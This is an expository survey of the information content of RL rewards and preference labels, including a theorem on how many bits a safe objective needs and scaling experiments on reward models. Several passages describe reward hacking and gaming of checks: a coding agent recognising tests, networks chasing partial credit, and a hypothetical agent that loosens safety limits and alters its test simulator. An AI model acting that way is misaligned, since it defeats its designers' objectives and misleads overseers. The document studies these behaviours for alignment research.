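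Low pass rates cause a further loss of information when the baseline is the group's average reward. At a pass rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no successes. Every reward in such a group equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't update the model. A model that always fails therefore learns nothing from these rewards, which is one reason developers pretrain models so extensively first and then choose problems of middling difficulty.

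Long attempts also reduce the number of bits per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the information gained late in pretraining at about three bits per token. It estimates that reasoning models at the time were writing more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and that the longest tasks that models could complete half the time took about a million. A pass/fail verdict supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token in the first case and less than 0.000001 in the second. All these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training.

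### Graded scores and scores for each step

A graded score can supply more bits because it can take more values. A mark from 0 to 10 can supply up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number can supply up to 32 in theory, but according to the Oxford essay, a model probably couldn't use more than a few of them.

Scoring each step raises the limit further, to T bits for T pass/fail scores. *sft v rl* gives an example that reaches this limit, in which the model guesses a hidden string of T coin tosses and a separate score marks each guess right or wrong. One attempt reveals the entire string, because every wrong guess also identifies the right one. A single score for the whole string would reveal almost nothing, since the chance of guessing every toss correctly is one in 2ᵀ. The extra scores only help if they contain new information. Lu gives a limit of H(r) when each step has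 its own advantage, where r is the sequence of rewards. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, H(r) is at most one bit, however the method divides the credit among the steps.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a model writes its own attempts and a second model, the teacher, grades every token. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model trained this way scored 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The additional bits from grading every token describe how the teacher would have written the answer, so they are about the designer's objective only to the extent that the teacher's behaviour reflects it.

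A higher ceiling can also make no difference, or do harm. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* trained small networks to memorise one of N values. Networks that saw the value needed two attempts, while those told only pass or fail needed 19 for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The paper attributes the gap to the one-bit limit, but if each verdict had carried a full bit, seven attempts would have been enough for N = 100. The pass rate explains the numbers better, because the verdict on a guess with a 1% chance of success carries only 0.08 bits.

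A third group received a score at each step for how close the guess was. It needed 7,004 attempts for N = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 for the larger sizes. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, saying the networks collected partial credit for near misses instead of finding the value. The result shows that the range of possible scores is a poor guide to how much a learner will get from them, though this is one small experiment and the attempt to repeat it with language models mostly failed to converge.

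### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes within ten, which is much faster than these counts would suggest. Ten updates at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch size involve 5,120 attempts and therefore supply at most 5,120 bits. Pretraining supplies that many in several pages of text, too little to be expected to transform a model.

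The likely explanation is that the two kinds of training supply bits about different things. Most of the bits in a page of text concern choices of wording that have nothing to do with solving a problem, whereas a verdict concerns only whether an attempt succeeded. Morris and colleagues make a version of this argument, in which a model produces a great deal of new text during reinforcement learning, but most of it is noise, and the useful information is in the rewards, at most k bits for k attempts at a prompt. Over many attempts, training repeatedly reinforces features of the text that go with success, while the effects of unrelated features cancel out. Training on a worked solution provides no such comparison to separate the parts that mattered from the incidental details, so the model has to learn both.

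A few relevant bits can also have a large effect on a model that already knows a lot. If a pretrained model has a thousand ways of approaching a problem and one of them works reliably, ten bits are enough to pick it out. The same ten bits would do little for an untrained network, which would need far more to learn the approach from scratch.

The ceiling still matters because it limits how much information training can add to a model. Suppose a developer wants to send someone the finished model, and the receiver already has the starting model, the training program, the problems and the random seeds. The developer needs to send only the rewards, because the receiver can use them to replay the run. The conditional complexity of the finished model, given what the receiver has, is therefore at most the number of bits in the rewards, plus a small overhead. With those inputs fixed, a run with N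 bits of reward can end in at most 2ᴺ different models, however many weights they have.

This limits how many different models training can produce, but not how much they can differ from the original model. One bit is enough to select between a model that answers every question and one that refuses them all. The limit also doesn't apply to ability. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Every win and loss followed from those rules and the program's own moves, so in principle a computer with unlimited time could have worked out the best play from the rules alone.

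The ceiling matters more for information that no amount of computation can produce, such as the vocabulary of a language or the wishes of a particular person. The Oxford essay suggests that it may also reduce breadth: reinforcement learning can take a model very far on the tasks that developers choose, but may bring fewer benefits to the thousands of subjects that pretraining covers.

### When the reward is wrong

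The objective for maths problems, "reward correct answers", takes very few bits to state. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew this rule could predict every verdict and so would learn nothing from them. The 320,000 bits in the MATH calculation are informative only to a model that cannot yet do the mathematics. They give that model usable information about how to satisfy the rule, but almost none about what the designer wants.

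The argument about relevance also assumes that the reward is correct, which is in doubt in alignment. A coding agent that passes its tests half the time receives one bit per attempt, whether it passes by fixing the program or by writing code that recognises the tests. If recognising the tests succeeds more often, the agent will learn to do that, by the same process that Morris and colleagues describe. Anything that correlates with high reward accumulates, including the checker's mistakes, while anything the designer cares about but the checker ignores cancels out with the noise.

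Marklund and colleagues measure information about the designer's real preferences as I(r\*; r̂), which may include only a tiny share of the bits in the rewards. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 two-way preference labels, then uses it to give a pass or fail to 5.3 million attempts. The verdicts may contain up to 5.3 million bits. The labels contributed at most 10,000 bits about the objective, or 0.2% of that, and noise in human judgements lowers the figure further. Pretraining may also have given the reward model some information about the objective, but that information was there before the first attempt. Another five million attempts would roughly double the number of bits in the verdicts without adding any information about what the designer wants.

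## A theorem on how many bits a safe objective needs

The counts for labels and rewards are upper limits on how much information feedback can carry. They don't show how much information an AI needs before it can safely pursue an objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, gives a lower limit on that amount. It proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI will do badly by the designer's standards unless its objective contains at least a certain number of bits about the designer's preferences.

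As before, r\* is the designer's real preferences, here with scores between −1 and 1. The proxy r̂ is what the AI builds from the designer's message. The AI builds the proxy before it learns how its environment works, meaning how likely each outcome is under each policy (a complete plan of behaviour). It then adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The size of the specification is the mutual information I(r\*; r̂).

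### Why the message must be at least that long

The earlier bound on message length, k ≥ I(r\*; r̂), follows in three steps. The entropy H(M) of a k-bit message M is at most k, the proxy cannot share more information with the message than the message contains, and the data processing inequality gives the last step:

k ≥ H(M) ≥ I(M; r̂) ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

The message could be a set of preference labels, a reward function in code or a constitution. If its length can vary, the logarithmic saving is tiny, at most about 23 bits on average for a proxy with 2.3 million bits of information about r\*.

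### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a robot follows a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences, such as the output of an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and does nothing useful or harmful. The highest expected score of any such policy is called the contemporary value, V₀, and represents the value of the world before anyone deployed an AI.

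In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises an uninformed reward function, such as an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. The resulting world may look nothing like the one people know. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true score from optimising an uninformed reward, and is probably close to zero, according to the paper.

The safety threshold, V†, lies between these two values, and any expected score below it is catastrophic. An AI that tried to minimise r\* could do much worse.

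The last ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments that the AI might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 then states that an AI whose expected score reaches the threshold must have a proxy with

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V†‖b)

Here D is the KL divergence between two yes/no events with probabilities V† and b. The baseline b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true score when the AI optimises the best uninformed reward. The theorem also requires that the scores of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing what is attainable reveals nothing about what is good.

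### The proof in a simple case

The paper first proves the result for a world in which every outcome is either safe (score 1) or unsafe (score 0). Each outcome has a random label from 1 to L. The environment also draws a label, and the AI can reach only outcomes with that label, so each outcome has an attainability of 1/L.

Each label works like a circumstance with its own menu of possible outcomes. The AI finds out which circumstance it is in and picks the outcome on that menu that the proxy ranks highest. The designer has to finish the proxy before anyone knows the circumstance, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first on all L menus, even though the AI will use only one.

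Suppose that 1% of the items on each menu are safe. Without information from the designer, the first choice is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least

D(0.5‖0.01) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

A first choice that is always safe would take log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Since the scores are independent, information about one menu doesn't help with the next, and the bits needed for each menu add up. Specifying some menus carefully and neglecting others doesn't reduce the total, because the divergence is convex and a given average reliability takes the fewest bits when every menu is equally reliable. The total is at least 2.33 × L bits.

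The general proof ranks all outcomes by proxy score. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, even a perfect AI must often settle for something further down the list, and its results spread over at least a million entries. For the AI to reach the threshold, the top million entries must have an average true score at or above it, and each of them requires bits in the same way as a menu.

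### Putting numbers into the bound

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, the size of a short book in plain text. If each preference label carried 0.40 bits, as in the earlier example of judges who agree 75% of the time, the designer would need at least 5.8 million labels. These would be expensive, but a large company might be able to afford them.

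| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a thousand | 2,330 | 290 bytes |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | one in a million | 208,000 | 26 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | one in a million | 9.0 million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Making the baseline 10,000 times smaller raises the bound less than fourfold, whereas the bound changes in direct proportion to attainability. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real AI system, and attainability depends heavily on how finely one describes an outcome. If the description includes every log entry to the millisecond, almost no particular outcome is attainable.

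Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure in their own example, a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome in this example is the full record of future requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Since any one outcome is unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of safe outcomes, and so millions or billions of terabytes.

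Most of the difference from 290 kilobytes comes from replacing 2.33 bits per outcome with terabytes, which seems too high. The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and not the bits needed to write one out in full. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They could conceivably be that rare, because nearly all terabyte-long strings of characters are gibberish. But anyone who has seen a server log can rule out the gibberish without consulting the designer, so those bits carry little information about the designer's preferences.

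### Are the scores of outcomes independent?

Chess is a good test of the independence condition. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) use it as an example of an objective that is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The number of possible games is astronomical, and even a perfect player can rarely force a particular one, because the opponent also chooses moves. If each game had an independent score, Theorem 1 would require an enormous specification, but the actual one fits on a single line because the same rule scores every game.

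Theorem 2 allows for this kind of generalisation. It divides outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same score and the scores of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. A strong player can win against most opponents, so the group "games I win" has an attainability near one, and a bound of millions of bits shrinks to a few bits.

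Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping would help the coding agent nearly as much. They consider an environment without randomness and assume that if the AI can reach one outcome in a group of similar outcomes, it can reach them all. A group is then as hard to reach as any one of its members, so the bound doesn't change. This conclusion depends entirely on that assumption. If a group instead contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable one time in a million independently of the others, the AI can reach the group about one time in a thousand, and the 290 kilobytes fall to 290 bytes.

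It therefore matters whether human preferences divide the future into broad groups that contain no terrible outcomes. The paper gives a reason to doubt that they do. Suppose a power company rewards its coding agent for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outcomes with few outages, which looked good as a group, now include a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer can correct this reward once someone spots the problem, but the paper's concern is that there are too many such problems to list in advance. This is plausible for an AI much more inventive than its designer, but the argument is informal, and the theorem takes the groups as given.

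Full independence is also too strong an assumption. The proxy can't contain more information about r\* than r\* itself contains, and independent scores for infinitely many outcomes would give r\* infinite entropy. A person's values can't have infinite entropy, because a person can hold only a finite amount of information.

### Perfect optimisers and objectives about outcomes

The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes, which the paper calls consequentialist. Deontological objectives score actions directly, as when developers train a model to imitate people. The restriction matters because an instruction about actions can be both safe and very short. "Do nothing" is two words, and in the paper's examples it preserves roughly the contemporary value, which is above the threshold. But an objective that stays safe while the AI searches freely for ways to achieve it may need millions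 of bits. Developers have a reason to want such objectives, because they can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

The AI in the theorem also knows its environment completely and finds the best policy for its proxy. No existing system does this. Developers usually stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a model with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model does not explicitly optimise anything, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it did. In their abstract, they extend the results to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the results apply to the models those pipelines produce.

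The theorem may understate the difficulty, because it gives only a necessary number of bits. A proxy with far more can still fail, depending on which states it gets wrong. Van Roy describes a world with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate goal with a reward of −1 per step, and a final goal with a large reward M. After reaching the final goal, the AI returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about the common state and the final goal but gives the intermediate goal a reward of M/20. If the time in the common state is long enough, the AI will stay at the intermediate goal forever. Its true reward will then be −1 per step, the worst possible average.

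People's choices can introduce this error because they tend to favour progress towards a goal. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using human comparisons of short clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the agent stalled at the top.

### How much pretraining might already supply

The theorem bounds the total information the proxy contains about r\*, whatever its source. A language model's pretraining data contains a great deal about what people want, and this could count towards the total. At about one bit per token, a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains about ten trillion bits. If only one bit in four million concerned the designer's preferences, that would still cover the 2.3 million bits in the example. But the corpus would make almost no difference to a requirement of millions of terabytes, since all of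 it comes to little more than one terabyte. Whether pretraining is enough therefore depends mostly on attainability, which nobody has measured.

The information also has to be in the objective itself. A model may know that people dislike blackouts while its training rewards low outage counts. A designer could try to use that knowledge through a short instruction such as "do what the operator would approve of". The theorem does not cover an AI that works out what the instruction means as it learns about its environment, because the theorem requires the proxy to be complete before that learning starts, and the operator is part of the environment.

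The mutual information can measure either the AI's uncertainty or the designer's. In the March paper, r\* is random because the AI doesn't know it. In a November follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prefer to start from the designer's uncertainty. They suppose that people could specify their preferences given enough time, but don't know what the specification would look like before they make the effort. Under this interpretation, what the AI has already read does not reduce the starting uncertainty, and pretraining text counts as one source of the proxy's bits.

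The follow-up also criticises a definition that the authors used in an early version of the March paper, the value that a highly competent agent would achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They object that it relies on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. The replacement, orthogonal value, is the expected score of a course of events that is independent of r\* and has the shortest possible description, such as a *Minecraft* world made entirely of air. Performance is then catastrophic to the degree that it falls from the value of deploying no AI towards the orthogonal value. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, every outcome has the same expected score, so the orthogonal value would equal V̄ and the bound would stay the same. In more realistic settings, the orthogonal value could differ from V̄. As of early December 2026, no other researchers appear to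 have published a direct reply to the theorem.

### Two ways to need fewer bits

Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) concerns an AI that optimises less hard. The AI starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and shifts probability towards those with higher proxy scores, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting distribution. However few bits the designer can send, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation at which the AI does better than V₀. The only condition on the starting policies is that some of them might really be better than others.

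To prove this, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy that is almost all noise, with a small component of r\*. When the AI optimises only slightly, the noise cancels out on average and the r\* component remains. The improvement can be tiny. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy is one-tenth of r\* plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With an optimisation strength of 0.1, the expected score rises from 0.5 to about 0.5001. The theorem guarantees some gain, but it doesn't specify the size of the gain or how a developer would know when to stop.

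Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, reach a similar recommendation from a separate model. They favour designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. Their model assumes that training guarantees agreement between the AI's values and human values on all but a certain fraction of states. In a finite world where no state is perfect by human standards, a single disagreement is enough to allow catastrophe. In one example, a railway junction has four possible switch settings. The AI scores three exactly as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. If people consider some states perfect, the number of states the AI can be wrong about before catastrophe becomes possible grows in proportion to the number of perfect ones. These results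 show that dangerous values could satisfy the guarantee, but not that training is likely to produce them.

Limiting optimisation also limits what the AI can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences during deployment as well. The designer could react to what the AI does, the AI could ask when it is unsure, and it could learn from its surroundings. According to the follow-up paper, the surroundings would help because people have shaped the world to suit themselves and continue to do so, and because evolution has fitted human preferences to conditions on Earth, such as the amount of oxygen in the air.

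In the simple case, once the AI knows which of the million menus it faces, the designer can guarantee a safe choice with about 6.6 bits and ignore the other 999,999 menus. A thousand new circumstances would take about 6,600 bits. But the AI has to ask before it does any damage, and the designer has to understand the options well enough to answer. Van Roy points out that judging long and complex courses of action may take too much human effort, and suggests that an AI could make each comparison and give a short reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree.

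## Experiments that vary the number of preference labels

The theorem suggests that a safe objective may need millions of bits, yet reward models often improve very little after the first few tens of thousands of labels. Experiments that add, remove, flip or select labels can help explain why, though almost all measure performance rather than bits.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) made the first attempt to compare preference datasets systematically. They trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, and compared the datasets by scale, label noise and "information content".

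The researchers measured scale as the average gain in accuracy each time the training set doubled. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had the largest gains, at 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points per doubling. Larger models gained less than smaller ones on every dataset. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to pass 95% of the accuracy they reached with the full dataset, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

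Adding labels did not always improve scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety. The subject of the labels often mattered more than their number. SafeRLHF was the best dataset for safety at every size, and 10,000 of its labels beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

To measure "noise invariance", they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs and recorded what percentage of its peak accuracy each model kept.

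They measured "information content" by converting the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They called a pair "high information" if the similarity was below 0.8. This measure is not in bits, and it doesn't depend on the label, so it is the same whether an expert chose the label or it was picked at random. Also, when two responses are very different, it may be obvious which is better, and the learner then gains almost nothing from the label. With the number of pairs held constant, "high information" pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

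### Two early curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judge with a large "gold" reward model to produce 100,000 noise-free labels cheaply. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data worked no better than one, while four times as much new data helped substantially. The threshold therefore depended on the number of labels and not on the amount of training, at least in this setup. It is not a general minimum, since later models have learned from far fewer labels.

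Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to accuracy on its helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. The formula did not hold for a dataset of summaries, where the curves changed sharply between models of 200 million and 13 billion parameters.

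### Flipping the labels

When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, models kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy on two of the datasets, 85% to 94% on SafeRLHF and 79% to 93% on HH-RLHF. They describe all four datasets as fairly robust. The percentages overstate this robustness, however, because guessing is right half the time. A model that was 65% accurate with the original labels would keep 77% of that accuracy by guessing.

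The flips remove most of the information in the labels. If a judge is right 85% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves 64% of them right, and the information in each label falls from 0.39 bits to 0.06. This is about the same as losing six-sevenths of the dataset, or halving it nearly three times. SafeRLHF models gain 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the data, so they should lose about 7 to 13 points. They lost 6% to 15% of their accuracy, which is close. The same reasoning fails for HH-RLHF, where a seventh of the data should be nearly enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy, but the flips reduced accuracy by up to 21%.

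Accuracy also understates the damage, because it depends only on which response scored higher. Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels pushed the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%. A model that gives the better response a 60% chance instead of 90% is just as accurate, but its log loss on a correct label rises from 0.15 bits to 0.74.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this gap between accuracy and confidence on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by only 0.9 points. The average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were flipped, while a two-billion-parameter model needed 33% for the same drop. Wu then used the smaller model to choose the best of up to 64 responses (best-of-N). When trained with 50% of the labels flipped, it chose no better than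 chance, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. Its own scores still rose with the number of responses, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the chosen responses were improving.

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, while flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. If judges had labeled the close pairs at random, flipping those labels would have made no difference, because they would still have been random. The labels on close pairs must therefore have contained information that the models were using.

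Replacing labels at random introduces fewer errors than flipping them, since half of the random labels are correct by chance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels at random lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. Replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%.

### Millions of labels

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked test loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct labels.

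The shape of the loss curve depended on the type of test. On adversarial tests, in which the worse response is well written but wrong or irrelevant, loss kept falling for models of every size. On objective tests, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, while the smallest model did not improve on any of them. On subjective tests, where the labels record what people or GPT-4 preferred, loss soon levelled off or rose.

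Style was one cause, because many judges preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers, while the models relied less on style as they trained and so scored lower. After adjustment for length, lists, headings and bold text, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most subjective tests. Even with this adjustment, the models did not improve with more data, and the researchers leave open why.

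Average accuracy can also stay flat while a model is still learning. On pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% very early and stayed there, but on pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, it started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. On a test made up mostly of the first kind of pair, accuracy would appear to stop improving very early.

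Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested whether the quality of preference pairs affects how much a reward model improves as more are added. They collected 40 million pairs from public sources and checked them using human annotators, language models and intermediate reward models. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept improving the results. A model with eight billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs (1.8% of the 16 million), beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

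The figure of 290,000 leaves out the information that went into the checking. Annotators could use search engines and have code run to see whether it worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checks raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. The full procedure raised it to 74.2. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on some rejected pairs and used them. A label known to be wrong is as informative as one known to be right, but someone first has to determine that it is wrong.

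### Choosing which labels to use

Some researchers select a small subset of existing labels. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, and kept the 10% of comparisons where other reward models most strongly agreed that the preferred response was better. Models trained on this subset scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test with an AI judge, than the same models trained on the whole dataset.

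This need not contradict the idea that predictable labels carry little information, because selection took place after labelling and so could remove errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model preferred the rejected response in a noticeable share of pairs in UltraFeedback and another dataset. The reward models used for filtering also contribute what they learned from their own labels. Some of the gains in DPO may come from the text of the responses, since the method trains on that as well as on the labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred responses is the main influence on performance.

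By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with a small difference in reward. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses pairs before anyone labels them and treats near-ties as the most informative. It reports better reward-model accuracy and best-of-N results than existing methods.

When a learner is unsure which of two responses will be preferred, how much a label tells it depends on why it is unsure. Suppose the learner considers two reward models equally likely to be right. For one pair of responses, the first model gives response A a 90% chance of winning and the second gives it 10%. For another pair, both models give it 50%. The learner's overall prediction is 50% for each pair, but a label on the first pair carries 0.53 bits of information about which reward model is right, while a label on the second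 carries none. A label also carries none when both models give response A a 95% chance.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a selection rule called InfoGain, which picks the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with the reward model's parameters. Unlike cosine similarity, mutual information is measured in bits, but here it measures information about the parameters of a chosen model, not directly about the designer's objective. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a simpler related rule, InfoMax, which picks the pair of responses with the widest confidence interval for the probability that one beats the other. It therefore skips pairs that the learner already predicts with confidence to be ties.

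*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in labels. The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices by a simulated judge, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. It updates both its reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, so new comparisons use the language model's latest responses, and it chooses which responses to compare using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. It also adds a small positive constant to each reward, which prevents the collapse in performance that earlier online methods suffered. The tenfold reduction therefore reflects several changes combined. The researchers extrapolate that their method would need only a million labels to match ordinary training on a billion.

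Selecting pairs by uncertainty does not always work better than selecting them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random pairs with pairs chosen by a two-stage rule, first by uncertainty and then by the size of the reward gap, at the same labelling budget, and finds the random pairs hard to outperform.

### Why a curve goes flat

A flat curve has at least five explanations, and each predicts a different result if the experimenter changes something other than the number of labels.

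| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is simple | Simulate judges with objectives of known complexity | Simpler objectives level off sooner |
| The labels are redundant | Add equally accurate labels on new kinds of prompts | Performance rises again |
| The labels are too noisy | Have the same kinds of pairs labelled more carefully | Performance rises again |
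| The model already knew | Compare models with different earlier training | Better-prepared models need fewer labels |
| The test is too easy | Give the same models a harder test | Differences reappear |

There is good evidence that test scores can level off while a model is still learning. Liu and colleagues found that as models improved from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, their scores on newer tests might rise, fall or stay the same. In *WorldPM*, the 72-billion-parameter model's choices among 256 responses were best on one test after 600,000 training pairs, but kept improving on another until 10 million pairs.

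Label noise also matters, as the gain from careful annotation in *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows. It is probably severe in HH-RLHF, where Wu's 50 participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But noise cannot explain every flat curve, because returns also diminish when the labels come from a gold reward model that always picks the response it scores higher and so makes no random errors.

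Several results suggest that models already contain much of the information that the labels provide. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) used up to 500 labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. The paper then used the probe to label about 50,000 more pairs and trained the language model on those pairs with DPO. For four out of five models, this worked better than training directly on the 500 original labels. Direct training needed somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels to match it.

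Like other synthetic data, the 50,000 new labels add no information about what the annotators wanted. For HH-RLHF, where agreement is about 63%, 500 labels carry about 25 bits about which responses are better if each label is right 63% of the time, or about 100 bits if 63% is how often two annotators with independent errors agree. With so little information, the labels probably selected a distinction that the models had already learned. Small models could not make this distinction when asked directly. Qwen 3 0.6B was right about half the time on all three datasets, while a probe on the same model was right 58% to 75% of the time.

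This head start depends on whose preferences the labels record. In PRISM, a dataset from people in many countries, Galatolo and Beloucif found that a pretrained model's average activity differed between preferred and rejected responses. The difference largely disappeared in the aligned version of the model.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained 72-billion-parameter models on three smaller datasets, with and without the earlier StackExchange stage of preference training. On a test of judging code, that stage raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% with 7,000 labels, from 67.3% to 70.2% with 100,000, and from 72.2% to 73.5% with 800,000. The datasets differ in more than size, but the gain shrank as they grew, as one would expect if later labels partly repeat what the model has learned from earlier ones.

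A seven-billion-parameter model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for one trained on all topics. The scores may be close because preferences are simple, with a few general standards covering most subjects, or because labels on other subjects are redundant, since the model already knew those standards and training on mathematics was enough to bring them out. None of these studies varied the complexity of the objective while holding the model and test constant, so they provide no direct evidence that human preferences are simple.

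### Comparison with the logarithmic law

The (k/2) log n law describes total information, so test results should follow a different curve. Under that law, each new label adds information proportional to 1/n. For an ideal learner, this equals the gap between its average log loss on new labels and the minimum set by the judge's noise. Doubling the number of labels should therefore halve the gap, and the shortfall in accuracy should shrink about as fast. A model 4 points below its accuracy ceiling at 10,000 labels would be 2 points below at 20,000 and 1 point below at 40,000.

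Anthropic's formula instead adds about a point each time the number of labels doubles. These gains cannot continue forever, but over the measured range they fade more slowly than the law predicts for a fixed k. Either k grows with the dataset, or the networks learn less efficiently than an ideal learner.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide the most detailed test of how a trained policy's performance grows. They assume that every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and that only a fraction p of responses suit any given prompt. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence from the starting policy, they prove that the average improvement is at most

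σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and an AI can do no better than choose the best suitable one. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution improves only as √(ln n), since exceptional draws are rare. The bound holds whether or not the labels are noisy, and the paper constructs datasets that come within a constant factor of it.

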